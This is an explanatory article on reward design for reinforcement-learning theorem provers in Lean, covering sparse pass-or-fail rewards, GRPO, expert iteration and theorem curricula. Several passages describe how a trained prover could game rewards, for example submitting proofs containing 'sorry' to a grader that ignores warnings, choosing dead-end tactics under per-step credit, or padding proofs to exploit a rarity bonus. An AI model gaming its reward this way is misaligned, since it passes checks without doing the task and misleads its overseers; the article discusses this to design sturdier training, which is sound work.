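# Reward design beyond pass-or-fail in reinforcement learning for formal theorem proving

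## How a proof assistant produces a reward, and why the reward is sparse

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks mathematical proofs written as code by people or programs. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best-known examples. In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes attempts, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. The two combine easily because a proof assistant can mark a proof without human help. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the prover AlphaProof this way on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. With AlphaProof at its core, their system matched the score of a silver medallist at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

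A proof assistant judges each proof either valid or invalid, so the basic reward has only two values. A prover that fails every attempt at a hard theorem gets the same reward each time and learns nothing from it. Reward design in this field either adds to the basic reward, such as credit for a lemma (a separately proved result that the main proof uses) or a penalty for length, or changes the conditions under which the prover receives it.

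Formal proving had advanced a great deal by late 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) had solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the leading North American undergraduate mathematics competition, by 25 August. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis.

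### A short proof, goal by goal

Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, illustrate Lean with one of the easiest problems the Putnam competition ever set. A simplified version of it asks for a proof that any product of two integers, each at least 2, has the form xy + x + y + 1 with x and y positive:

```lean
theorem product_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : a ≥ 2) (hb : b ≥ 2) :
    ∃ x y : ℤ, x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ a * b = x * y + x + y + 1 := by
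  use a - 1, b - 1
  constructor
  linarith
  constructor
  linarith
  ring
```

Everything before `by` is the statement. Each line after it is a tactic, a command that closes the current goal or turns it into simpler goals. The proof state consists of the open goals at a given point and the hypotheses available there (here, that a and b are integers of at least 2).

| Tactic | Goals still open afterwards |
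|---|---|
| (start) | some positive x and y satisfy `a*b = x*y + x + y + 1` |
| `use a - 1, b - 1` | `a - 1 > 0` and `b - 1 > 0` and `a*b = (a-1)*(b-1) + (a-1) + (b-1) + 1`, as one goal |
| `constructor` | `a - 1 > 0`; separately, the rest |
| `linarith` | `b - 1 > 0` and the equation, as one goal |
| `constructor` | `b - 1 > 0`; separately, the equation |
| `linarith` | the equation |
| `ring` | none |

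The tactic `constructor` splits an "and" into its parts, `linarith` proves linear inequalities, and `ring` verifies algebraic identities. All the mathematical thought is in the first line, which gives the right x and y. Tsoukalas and colleagues make the same point about the original problem, where the language model GPT-4o found the values and automated tactics completed the proof.

A writer who cannot yet prove part of a theorem can put `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the statement provisionally and prints a warning. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib Manual*, the command `#print axioms` also reveals the gap, because a theorem that rests on `sorry` depends on an extra axiom, `sorryAx`.

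### Parsing, elaboration and the kernel

The language reference for Lean divides the processing of a file into stages. Parsing turns the characters into a syntax tree, and a missing bracket causes a failure here. Elaboration translates the tree into Lean's core language, a small and fully explicit logic. Tactics run during elaboration, so this is the stage at which Lean logs errors and warnings and stores the proof state at each point in the script. Its product is a proof term, a complete record of the argument in the core language. The kernel, a small type checker, then tests whether that term follows the rules of the logic and really proves the stated theorem. (In practice Lean interleaves the stages and finishes one top-level command before it parses the next.)

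Tactics are large, complicated programs, but the kernel still has to accept the term that a tactic builds, so a bug in a tactic leads at worst to a confusing error message, as Lean's chapter on tactics explains. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a sceptic needs to trust only the kernel, however complex the program that found the proof. This holds only if the user exports the proof and checks it separately. Otherwise, the user is also trusting the parser and the elaborator.

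The distinction between elaboration and kernel checking also matters for rewards, because the two stages yield different amounts of information. The kernel either accepts or rejects a finished proof. Elaboration shows which tactics failed, with what error messages, and which goals remained. Most proposals for a richer reward use this information, which is lost when training uses only the final reward, the pass-or-fail signal for a complete proof.

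Even the final reward must be defined carefully. A file containing `sorry` compiles with a warning and no error, so a grader that ignores all warnings would reward it. For the certification of the Riemann hypothesis, where the stakes were high, the Lean and Mathlib communities separately confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the library compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. They ran the independent checkers on an inert export so that malicious code in the source files could not affect them. Such safeguards matter in training too, because reinforcement learning favors any exploit that earns the reward. A kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Aleph's run on PutnamBench turned up 28 problems whose Lean version did not match the English, and the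 benchmark's maintainers accepted corrections to all of them.

### From a verdict to a training signal

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text (a token). The policy attempts a theorem by generating text, which Lean then checks. An attempt's advantage is how much better it scored than expected. This value determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt.

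*Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two families of prover. A whole-proof prover writes the entire script before submitting it, so the compute per attempt is predictable, but it gets no feedback from Lean along the way. A stepwise prover reads the current proof state, proposes one tactic, lets Lean run it and reads the new state, while a search procedure chooses which of many partial proofs to extend. In LeanInteract's *tactic mode*, for example, a program submits the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, receives the open goal, and then applies tactics to it one at a time. The developers warn that this feature may reject some valid proofs, in which case the prover would wrongly receive a reward of zero.

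Search of this kind takes a lot of compute. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) lists a stepwise system, InternLM2.5-StepProver, that proved 58.5% of a standard test set with a budget of 4 × 32 × 600 search expansions per problem. The paper's own whole-proof model reached 59.2% with 64 attempts. The budgets are not directly comparable, because an expansion is a single step and an attempt is a full script, but the gap is wide enough to explain the appeal of whole-proof training. More recent agents combine the two approaches. Aleph's successful PutnamBench proofs contained about 18 lemmas and theorems each and took an average of 2,538 calls to Lean.

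Both Zhang and colleagues and Kim and Yun train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes a group of G attempts at the same theorem. If their rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The group's own average thus serves as the expectation, and no second model has to predict it. Training then raises the probability of the attempts with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. To keep any single update small, Zhang and colleagues clip the ratio of new to old probability to between 0.8 and 1.2.

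With pass-or-fail rewards, if k of the G attempts succeed, the formula gives each success an advantage of √((1−s)/s) and each failure −√(s/(1−s)), where s = k/G. If 16 of 32 attempts succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +5.6 and the 31 failures get about −0.18 each, so a rare success has a strong effect on the update. The advantages don't depend on the reward values chosen for pass and fail. Zhang and colleagues give a failed proof a negative reward instead of zero, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

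Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. In the proof above, the line that supplies x and y would get the same credit as the two routine uses of `constructor`. If a script supplied the same x and y but failed on the last line, training would discourage that useful step along with the mistake.

### The arithmetic of sparsity

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator in the formula is zero and the group contributes no gradient, that is, no direction in which to adjust the policy. (Some versions of GRPO also penalize drift from a reference model. That penalty goes on acting, but it contains no information about the theorem.) If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is

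$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

as Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, set out. The second term covers groups in which everything fails. For groups of 32 it gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups with no success | Average number of groups until one contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.04 |
| 1% | 72% | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 32 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 313 |

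Larger groups of attempts are more likely to include a success, but they require more compute. A 50% chance of at least one success takes 69 attempts if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, and 693 if each has a 0.1% chance.

The first term, for groups in which every attempt succeeds, likewise becomes large as p approaches 100%. If the policy proves a theorem 99% of the time, all 32 attempts in a group succeed 72% of the time, and those groups also contribute nothing. At p = 50%, the chance that all 32 attempts have the same outcome is below one in a billion. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization (2026)* also concludes, from the structure of the gradient, that only problems with some successes and some failures produce a meaningful signal.

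Published benchmark scores allow a rough estimate of how often real provers fail every attempt in a group. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of theorems that a prover proves in at least one of k attempts. For a single theorem, the chance of this is 1 − (1−p)^k, or one minus the chance that all k attempts fail. Two common test sets are MiniF2F, which *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) describes as 488 olympiad-level problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Kim and Yun measured an existing prover, STP-Lean, at 55.9% pass@32 on MiniF2F's test portion and 17.2% on ProofNet's. If STP-Lean had been training on those theorems in groups of 32 attempts, about 44% of the groups on MiniF2F and 83% on ProofNet would have contained no valid proof.

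A calculation from the average success rate can underestimate how many groups are uniform, with every attempt passing or every attempt failing. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four attempts while training a language model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers. If every problem had been equally hard, at the model's initial accuracy of about 25%, some 32% of groups would have been uniform. In the log, 69% were uniform (55% all-fail and 14.5% all-pass), because the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly never solved others. These percentages come from one training run that did not involve Lean, so they do not carry over to theorem proving, but the same underestimate occurs wherever theorems vary in difficulty.

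The same paper also tests a simple remedy, a fixed advantage of +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 73.8%, against 28.4% for a GRPO variant that used the usual group average. Doubling the group size recovered most of the loss without the fixed advantage, bringing the GRPO variant to 81.7%, against 85.8% for the fixed advantage. The remedy may be a good one for moderately hard problems, but it helps little when p is very small. According to the paper's theorem, the expected update from an all-fail group is proportional to the gradient of p, which shrinks as p does. On a theorem that the policy proves once in ten thousand attempts, the update mostly makes the sampled wrong proofs less likely and does almost nothing to make a correct proof more likely.

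Rewards remain sparse on the hardest problems even as provers improve. When Tsoukalas and colleagues released PutnamBench in 2024, all the methods they tried together proved under 1% of it. Two years later, Aleph had solved all of it, but open research problems are still hard. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the best agent tested resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. That is a remarkable result for mathematics, but it would be a very sparse training signal, since the other 344 problems would give no reward.

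### Proxies, gaming and the designer's options

Ulusan and colleagues point out that under a pass-or-fail reward, a proof that fails at its final step earns the same zero as a hopeless one. The natural response is to reward progress, but no kernel can certify progress, so the designer must reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. For example, a bus company might pay drivers a bonus for punctuality as a proxy for good service, and a driver can earn it by skipping stops where people are waiting. This is called gaming, which means raising the measured reward without doing more of what the designer wanted.

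The short Lean proof has a similar loophole. Changing its first line to `use a, b` raises no error at that step, because the tactic only has to supply two integers. But the remaining equation, `a*b = a*b + a + b + 1`, is false for every permitted a and b, so no continuation can succeed. A reward of one point per accepted tactic would score this dead end as highly as the right choice. Kim and Yun, who use tactic-level feedback, acknowledge that a step can be sound in Lean's sense without helping to close the proof.

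A designer can intervene in four places, which differ in how far they expose the designer to this. The first is the supply of theorems. Zhang and colleagues kept only those that their model had proved between 2 and 16 times in 32 tries, which makes uniform groups rare. Reinforcement learning then raised their two models' pass@32 on MiniF2F from 54.9% to 56.6% and from 58.2% to 59.8%, modest gains that were weaker than they had hoped. The second is the choice of which attempts to keep as training data, for instance only the valid proofs. The third is the reward itself, which can include an auxiliary part, meaning any signal on top of the final one. The fourth is the search in stepwise provers, which can favour some partial proofs over others and so change what the policy learns from.

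The test for each such addition is whether a prover could earn reward from it without a valid proof of the target theorem. Filtering theorems passes easily because all reward still depends on the final check, although a system that invents its own theorems may end up producing trivial ones. Partial credit needs a different safeguard because it is meant to reward the prover even when the target remains unproved. Potential-based shaping, for example, rewards changes in a score assigned to proof states, and it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The safety of other forms depends on how hard the partial work is to fake.

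## Expert iteration: learning only from proofs that pass

Expert iteration is the simplest way to train a prover on a pass-or-fail signal. The prover searches for proofs of many theorems, the training software keeps the proofs that the proof assistant accepts, and the prover trains on them as it would on human-written proofs. The improved prover then searches again. The reward is still sparse, but more search produces more accepted proofs to learn from. Any richer reward has to outperform expert iteration, because a designer could use the same compute for another round of search.

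*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow tree search (the expert) chose moves, and a fast neural network (the apprentice) learned to predict them. The network then guided the next search, making it stronger. The guided search won 97% of its games against the same search without the network. Theorem proving has no opponent, so the model learns from the proofs that the proof assistant accepts.

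### The loop

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete version of expert iteration for Lean. The method starts with a base model trained on human-written proofs, and each round has four steps.

1. The current model searches for a proof of every theorem in the training set, usually once per round. A search expands up to 512 proof states and samples eight tactics at each.
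2. The software discards the failed searches. From each successful one it stores the tactics of the finished proof, each paired with the proof state in which the proof used it. It also stores every goal that the search visited, with the length of the proof found for that goal, or "infinite" if the search never proved it.
3. The software merges these records with those of all earlier rounds and removes duplicates across the whole collection. If several searches proved the same goal, it keeps the shortest length. Polu and colleagues found this global deduplication important for keeping the loop stable.
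4. The original base model, not the latest one, trains for one pass on the merged collection plus the human-written proofs. The result is the next round's model.

The loop also learns from failure, through the stored goals. The policy imitates only tactics from valid proofs, but the unproved goals help train an estimate of how promising a goal is, which the search uses to decide where to look next. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, measured the two parts separately in an earlier loop for Metamath, a proof language without powerful tactics. For their 700-million-parameter model, two rounds of training on new valid proofs raised the share of held-out theorems proved from 42.6% to only 43.2%, and adding the estimate raised it to 47.2%. A 160-million-parameter model gained more from the valid proofs, which raised its share from 34.8% to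 38.3%, and adding the estimate raised it to 40.7%.

Polu and colleagues then tested whether the loop proves more than repeated sampling alone. They generated 5,600 inequalities of controlled difficulty and ran the same searches with and without retraining between rounds. At the highest difficulty, the retrained models proved 6 of 800 inequalities and the fixed model proved none. Six is a small number, but the loop was given no example proofs at that level, so the retrained models reached it by learning from proofs of easier inequalities.

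*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran expert iteration on about 82,000 problems that software had translated into Lean. Because some translations were false, the prover tried to prove both each statement and its negation. The first round allowed 50 seconds per problem, and later rounds allowed up to an hour for each problem still unsolved. The prover proved or disproved 17% of the problems, which took 331 of the 21,364 CPU-days. The other 98.5% of the computing time went to problems that produced no proof to train on.

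### A policy gradient with weights of one and zero

Expert iteration looks like supervised learning, but it is also a form of reinforcement learning. Let R(x, y) be 1 if y is a valid proof of theorem x and 0 otherwise. The chance that the policy π proves x is the expected value of R. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of that chance is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{valid}}\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

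for N sampled attempts. The last sum is, up to scale, the gradient of ordinary training on the valid proofs. So each valid proof has weight 1 and each failure weight 0. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, make the same observation about their own training loss, which multiplies each example by a weight.

The match is exact only for the first update on whole proofs sampled from the current policy. Later updates reuse proofs from an older policy, and a stepwise prover gets its proofs from a search that is stronger than the policy alone. Deduplication also changes the weights, often for the better. If every theorem gets 32 attempts, one that the policy proves half the time yields 16 valid proofs on average, and one that it proves 1% of the time yields 0.32, so the easier theorem counts 50 times as much. Storing at most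 one proof per theorem lowers this ratio to about 3.6.

GRPO uses different weights. The table compares the two methods for a group of 32 attempts; under expert iteration, failures always have weight 0.

| Valid proofs in the group | Expert iteration, each valid proof | GRPO, each valid proof | GRPO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to train on | none to train on | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
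| 16 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 31 | 1 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | none |

Like GRPO, expert iteration learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Unlike GRPO, it keeps reinforcing proofs of theorems that the policy always proves, unless the designer removes those theorems from the pool. GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts, including any good steps in them. This moves probability away from observed mistakes, though some of it may go to other mistakes. Expert iteration doesn't train on failed attempts, so it doesn't penalize their good steps, but it also never learns what to avoid.

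Several recent provers train on verified proofs before starting reinforcement learning. This first stage makes successes common enough for each GRPO group to contain some. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 220,000 statements with verified proofs, many of them sampled from existing provers, before starting GRPO. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) uses a form of expert iteration to produce examples of translating problems into Lean, sketching proofs and completing them. It then uses online reinforcement learning with added checks against reward hacking, and the model proves 97.1% of MiniF2F's test problems within 72 attempts each. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) also relies on large-scale online reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how best to interact with Lean.

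### Why likely proofs crowd out rare ones

Both methods can reinforce only the proofs the prover already finds. Suppose a theorem has two valid proofs, a routine one the prover writes 20% of the time and an unusual one it writes 0.2% of the time. A batch of 32 attempts contains the unusual proof only 6% of the time, so most rounds train on the routine proof alone. Probabilities sum to one, so making the routine proof more likely takes probability from everything else, including the unusual proof.

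Averaging over many batches does not remove the effect. The simplest policy has one adjustable score for each possible proof and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For this policy, the expected gradient on the score of a valid proof y is π(y)(1 − p), where p is the total chance of success. That gives 0.16 for the routine proof and 0.0016 for the unusual one. A proof's probability rises only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all scores, which here is about 0.03 (if the failures are spread over very many different attempts). The unusual proof therefore becomes rarer, even though it earned the full reward every time it appeared. A neural network shares its parameters between proofs, so the size of the effect in practice has to be measured.

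Researchers call this narrowing "distribution sharpening". A sharpened prover needs fewer attempts for theorems it could already prove, but extra attempts help it less. One sign is a gain in pass@k that shrinks as k grows. The table gives gains in percentage points from three papers. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) applied GRPO to a fine-tuned prover. Zhang and colleagues list scores for their own models and for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an open 7-billion-parameter prover. The figures from Polu and colleagues compare their models before and after expert iteration on their full set of theorems.

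| Prover and method | Test set | Gain at small k | Gain at large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover, GRPO | MiniF2F test | +3.0 (k = 32) | +0.4 (k = 3,200) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, GRPO | MiniF2F test | +1.8 (k = 32) | +1.6 (k = 3,200) |
| Zhang and colleagues' DeepSeek-based model, GRPO | MiniF2F test | +1.7 (k = 32) | +2.3 (k = 128) |
| Polu and colleagues, expert iteration | held-out Mathlib theorems | +5.4 (k = 1) | +3.3 (k = 64) |
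| Polu and colleagues, expert iteration | MiniF2F validation | +5.1 (k = 1) | +6.1 (k = 64) |

Sharpening is a risk, but it does not always happen. Only Goedel-Prover's gain almost disappears, and the gain in the last row grows, perhaps because Polu and colleagues had added 327 exercises chosen to resemble MiniF2F. Polu and Sutskever found that overfitting to the training theorems, a related problem, did little harm to a single model's score but badly damaged the expert iteration loop. They attribute the damage to weaker exploration, and they stopped each round's training early to avoid it.

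### A bonus for improbable valid proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied sharpening directly in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They trained the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with GRPO for one pass over 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Wu and colleagues' search had already found proofs for nearly all of these theorems. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly raised pass@k for k up to 16. At large k (they tested up to 512), the trained model did worse than the original.

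They explain that better results at large k depend on reinforcing rare proofs. Because of clipping, one GRPO update can usefully raise a proof's probability by a factor of at most about 1.2. If the policy proves a theorem half the time, that factor raises pass@1 from 50% to 60% but leaves pass@512 at almost 100%. If it proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

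GRPO rarely did so. For the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked the attempts in each group by their probability under the original model. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely valid proofs but almost never that of the least likely, a pattern they call rank bias. They argue that GRPO's objective does not itself favour likely proofs, and they suspect that the optimizer causes the bias. The softmax example above shows that plain gradient ascent can produce a similar pattern. The bias also appeared in a toy problem with 128 possible actions that did not involve Lean.

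Their remedy reduces the reward for likely valid proofs:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right), \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

G is the number of attempts in the group, and the rank orders them from likeliest to least likely under the current policy. (The paper counts ranks from 1 in one place and from 0 in another; the calculations here start at 1.) A failed attempt earns zero whatever its rank. Take a group of eight with valid proofs at ranks 1, 2 and 7:

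| Rank | Valid | Plain reward | Plain advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | +1.29 | 0.78 | +1.11 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | +1.29 | 0.81 | +1.18 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | +1.29 | 0.97 | +1.56 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | no | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |

The unusual proof now gets about 1.4 times the push of the likeliest one, and the failures get the same push as before.

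If all eight attempts were valid, the ranks alone would create differences in reward, and training would discourage the more likely half of these correct proofs. He and colleagues avoid this by skipping every group whose plain rewards are all equal. Even with this rule, the formula does not guarantee that validity decides the direction of each update, although they state that it does. In a group of 32 where only the least likely attempt fails, the average reward is 0.85 and the most likely valid proof receives 0.76. Its advantage is −0.54, and the 12 most likely valid proofs all have negative advantages. This may do little harm on a theorem that the policy nearly always proves. Lowering β or skipping groups with very high success rates could prevent it.

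He and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the reward alone, taking two or three optimization steps per batch instead of one. The first step pushes the likely proofs to the clipping limit, so later steps act mainly on the rest. Each extra step adds about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise takes about 190. The number of training theorems solved during the single pass was as follows:

| Training method | Solved, of 9,600 |
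|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Bonus | 8,023 |
| Bonus and two steps per batch | 8,065 |

On the held-out theorems, the bonus substantially improved pass@k at large k and slightly reduced it at k = 1 and 2. The number of distinct proofs per training step fell and then recovered in the run with the bonus and two optimization steps per batch, but kept falling in the other runs. All the modified runs also penalized drift from the original model five times as strongly. When He and colleagues tested that change alone, it stopped the decline at large k but did not improve much on the original model. The bonus therefore appears to have an effect of its own, though extra optimization steps achieve much of the same gain.

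The advantage was less clear in a larger run on 11,000 theorems. On MiniF2F, the new model reached 50.6% at pass@128, against 51.2% for the DeepSeek team's own GRPO-trained version and 49.2% for the starting model. On the held-out theorems it reached 88.8%, against 87.5% and 83.1%. He and colleagues could not use the DeepSeek team's unreleased training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus. They also claim a substantial win over expert iteration in the introduction, but none of their result tables includes an expert-iteration run.

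Other remedies act on the model's weights. He and colleagues cite work on expert iteration that blends the trained weights with those of an early checkpoint to preserve diversity. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) also averages models for this reason, after both supervised and reinforcement learning.

### What a prover can gain from valid proofs alone

If the final check is sound, this loop rewards a prover only for valid proofs, but the prover can still fill its training data with proofs that teach it little.

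Easy theorems are the most obvious source. Many of the problems that Wu and colleagues' prover solved took almost no computing time. Ordinary best-first search, which expands the states to which the policy assigns the highest probability, found proofs averaging only 1.66 lines. Search guided by a critic (a learned model that scores unfinished proofs) found proofs averaging 4.44 lines. Wu and colleagues removed solved problems from the pool, which stops the search from collecting easy proofs repeatedly but doesn't supply harder theorems that the prover could still prove.

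Training on theorems with known proofs can also fail to help. Dong and colleagues tested a variant of their reinforcement learning that rewarded only direct, complete proofs, using Isabelle theorems whose human-written proofs the model had already been trained on. Pass@16 fell slightly, from 43.4% to 42.4%. Polu and colleagues did gain from a similar set-up in Lean, so the result is not general. Their loop searched for proofs step by step, which may have produced more proofs that differed from the human ones.

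Near-duplicates are harder to filter because a text comparison can count two scripts as different when they differ only in the name of a hypothesis or in a step that changes nothing. Polu and colleagues saw many such steps in their models' proofs, including rewrites with no effect. Wu and colleagues returned to problems with bloated proofs and searched for shorter proofs to train on.

The bonus for unlikely proofs could make padding worse. A proof's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every added token lowers it, and even a pointless comment can improve a valid proof's rank. The 512-token limit in He and colleagues' experiment restricts how much padding can be added, but a designer who uses the bonus with longer proofs should strip comments and useless steps before ranking.

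Heavy automation is a more debatable case. Polu and colleagues' model proved an inequality from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad with a single call to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities. The model had to supply useful hints, such as the fact that (b − a)² is never negative, and finding them takes some mathematical insight. Another competition problem needed only `refl`, which checks by computation that two sides are equal. Both proofs are valid, and a user who only wants the theorem proved has no reason to object.

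A policy trained on thousands of one-line proofs gets no practice at chaining non-trivial steps, and Polu and colleagues name the inability to chain more than two or three such steps as their models' main limitation. *Goedel-Prover* reports a similar drift after further training of its fine-tuned model. Certain syntactic patterns appeared more than three times as often after online training with GRPO, and seven times as often after offline training with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected outputs collected in advance. The paper interprets this as overfitting to shortcuts. Pass@32 rose in both cases, so a designer who tracked only that score would have missed the change.

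## Choosing and generating theorems of the right difficulty

A prover that fails every attempt at a hard theorem may succeed later if it first trains on easier theorems that need similar techniques. Changing which theorems the prover trains on can therefore address sparse rewards without changing the reward function. The designer has to decide which theorems the prover should attempt, and how to generate more when existing collections contain too few suitable ones.

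### The variance of a pass-or-fail reward

As before, let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that its average is the chance of success, p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, R² always equals R, so the average of R² is also p. The variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance, p(1 − p), has derivative 1 − 2p, so it reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

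The variance limits how much a policy can learn from a theorem. Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so for any parameter θ of the policy π,

$$\left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right| = \left|\mathbb{E}\!\left[(R-p)\,\frac{\partial\log\pi}{\partial\theta}\right]\right| \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi}{\partial\theta}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

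by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last factor measures how strongly the parameter affects the policy's output and does not involve the reward. If that factor is equal for two theorems, one with p = 1% allows at most a fifth of the gradient that one with p = 50% allows.

GRPO weakens the case for choosing theorems that the prover solves exactly half the time. It divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the updates from groups where most attempts succeed or most fail, so any group with both outcomes is useful.

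| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Variance, as a share of the maximum | Groups of 32 with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | almost 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 36% | 97% |
| 3% | 12% | 62% |
| 1% | 4% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |

The figures are the same for success rates of 90%, 97% and so on. With groups of 32 attempts, any theorem with a success rate between 10% and 90% is suitable. Smaller groups need a narrower range. With four attempts, 88% of groups are mixed at p = 50% but only 34% at p = 10%.

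### Filtering by measured success

A designer has to estimate p, and an estimate from k attempts has variance p(1−p)/k. With eight attempts, the standard error for a theorem with p = 50% is 18 percentage points. A theorem with p = 5% yields no proof in eight attempts 66% of the time, so a filter that drops every theorem without a success would usually drop it. Zhang and colleagues' filter used 32 attempts, so it made fewer such mistakes. The estimates also go out of date as the policy improves.

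*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), from Stanford University, filtered a large set of machine-translated problems. One prover made eight attempts at each problem, and the researchers removed those it proved more than half the time. A stronger prover then made eight attempts at each remaining statement and eight at its negation. The researchers removed statements that this prover proved more than twice, and statements it showed to be false by proving their negation. They then took a random 5,000 of the rest and removed those that the language model GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, which left 3,323 target theorems. No kernel checks GPT-5 mini's judgements, but a mistake can only remove a usable theorem or keep a useless one.

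In each round of training, the prover in this study also filtered its data, learning only from valid proofs of theorems it had proved in at most half of its eight attempts. With this rule, the prover solved slightly more targets than with a form of expert iteration. The rule clearly beat CISPO, a group-based method related to GRPO, under which the prover's output quickly lost its variety.

### Subgoals and easier variants

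If a collection has nothing in the useful range, a designer can make suitable theorems out of the hard ones. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), a larger language model outlined a proof with `sorry` in place of each step's argument, and each step became a subgoal to prove as a separate theorem. If a proof needs three steps and the prover proves each one 10% of the time, independently, an attempt at the whole theorem succeeds 0.1% of the time. By the table above, only 3% of groups would contain a success on the whole theorem, against 97% for each step. Goedel-Prover-V2 likewise generates synthetic problems of increasing difficulty to prepare the prover for theorems it cannot yet prove.

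The prover earns the ordinary final reward for proving each of these subgoals and variants as a separate theorem. Rewarding a subgoal proved inside an unfinished proof is a different design with different risks. An outline can still be useless, for example if one step is false or nearly as hard as the original theorem.

### AlphaProof's supply of theorems

Hubert and colleagues started with about 1 million problems in ordinary language. A fine-tuned Gemini language model translated them into about 80 million Lean statements, several for each problem. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, a single translation was correct 60% of the time. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning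 that followed.

A scheduler, the "matchmaker", chose a theorem for each attempt. Hubert and colleagues list its sampling weights in their supplement:

| Record of the theorem | Sampling weight |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 attempts so far | 1 |
| Some recent attempts succeeded and some failed | 1 |
| Consistently unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

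The second row is a rough version of the p(1−p) rule. Low weights are safer than removal, because a prover with a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. The matchmaker also gave more search to theorems with recent failed attempts. The budget started at 250 search simulations and grew by 17% with each recent failure, so 27 failures would bring it to the cap of 16,000. Extra search raises p for the same theorem, so it can also bring the theorem into the useful range.

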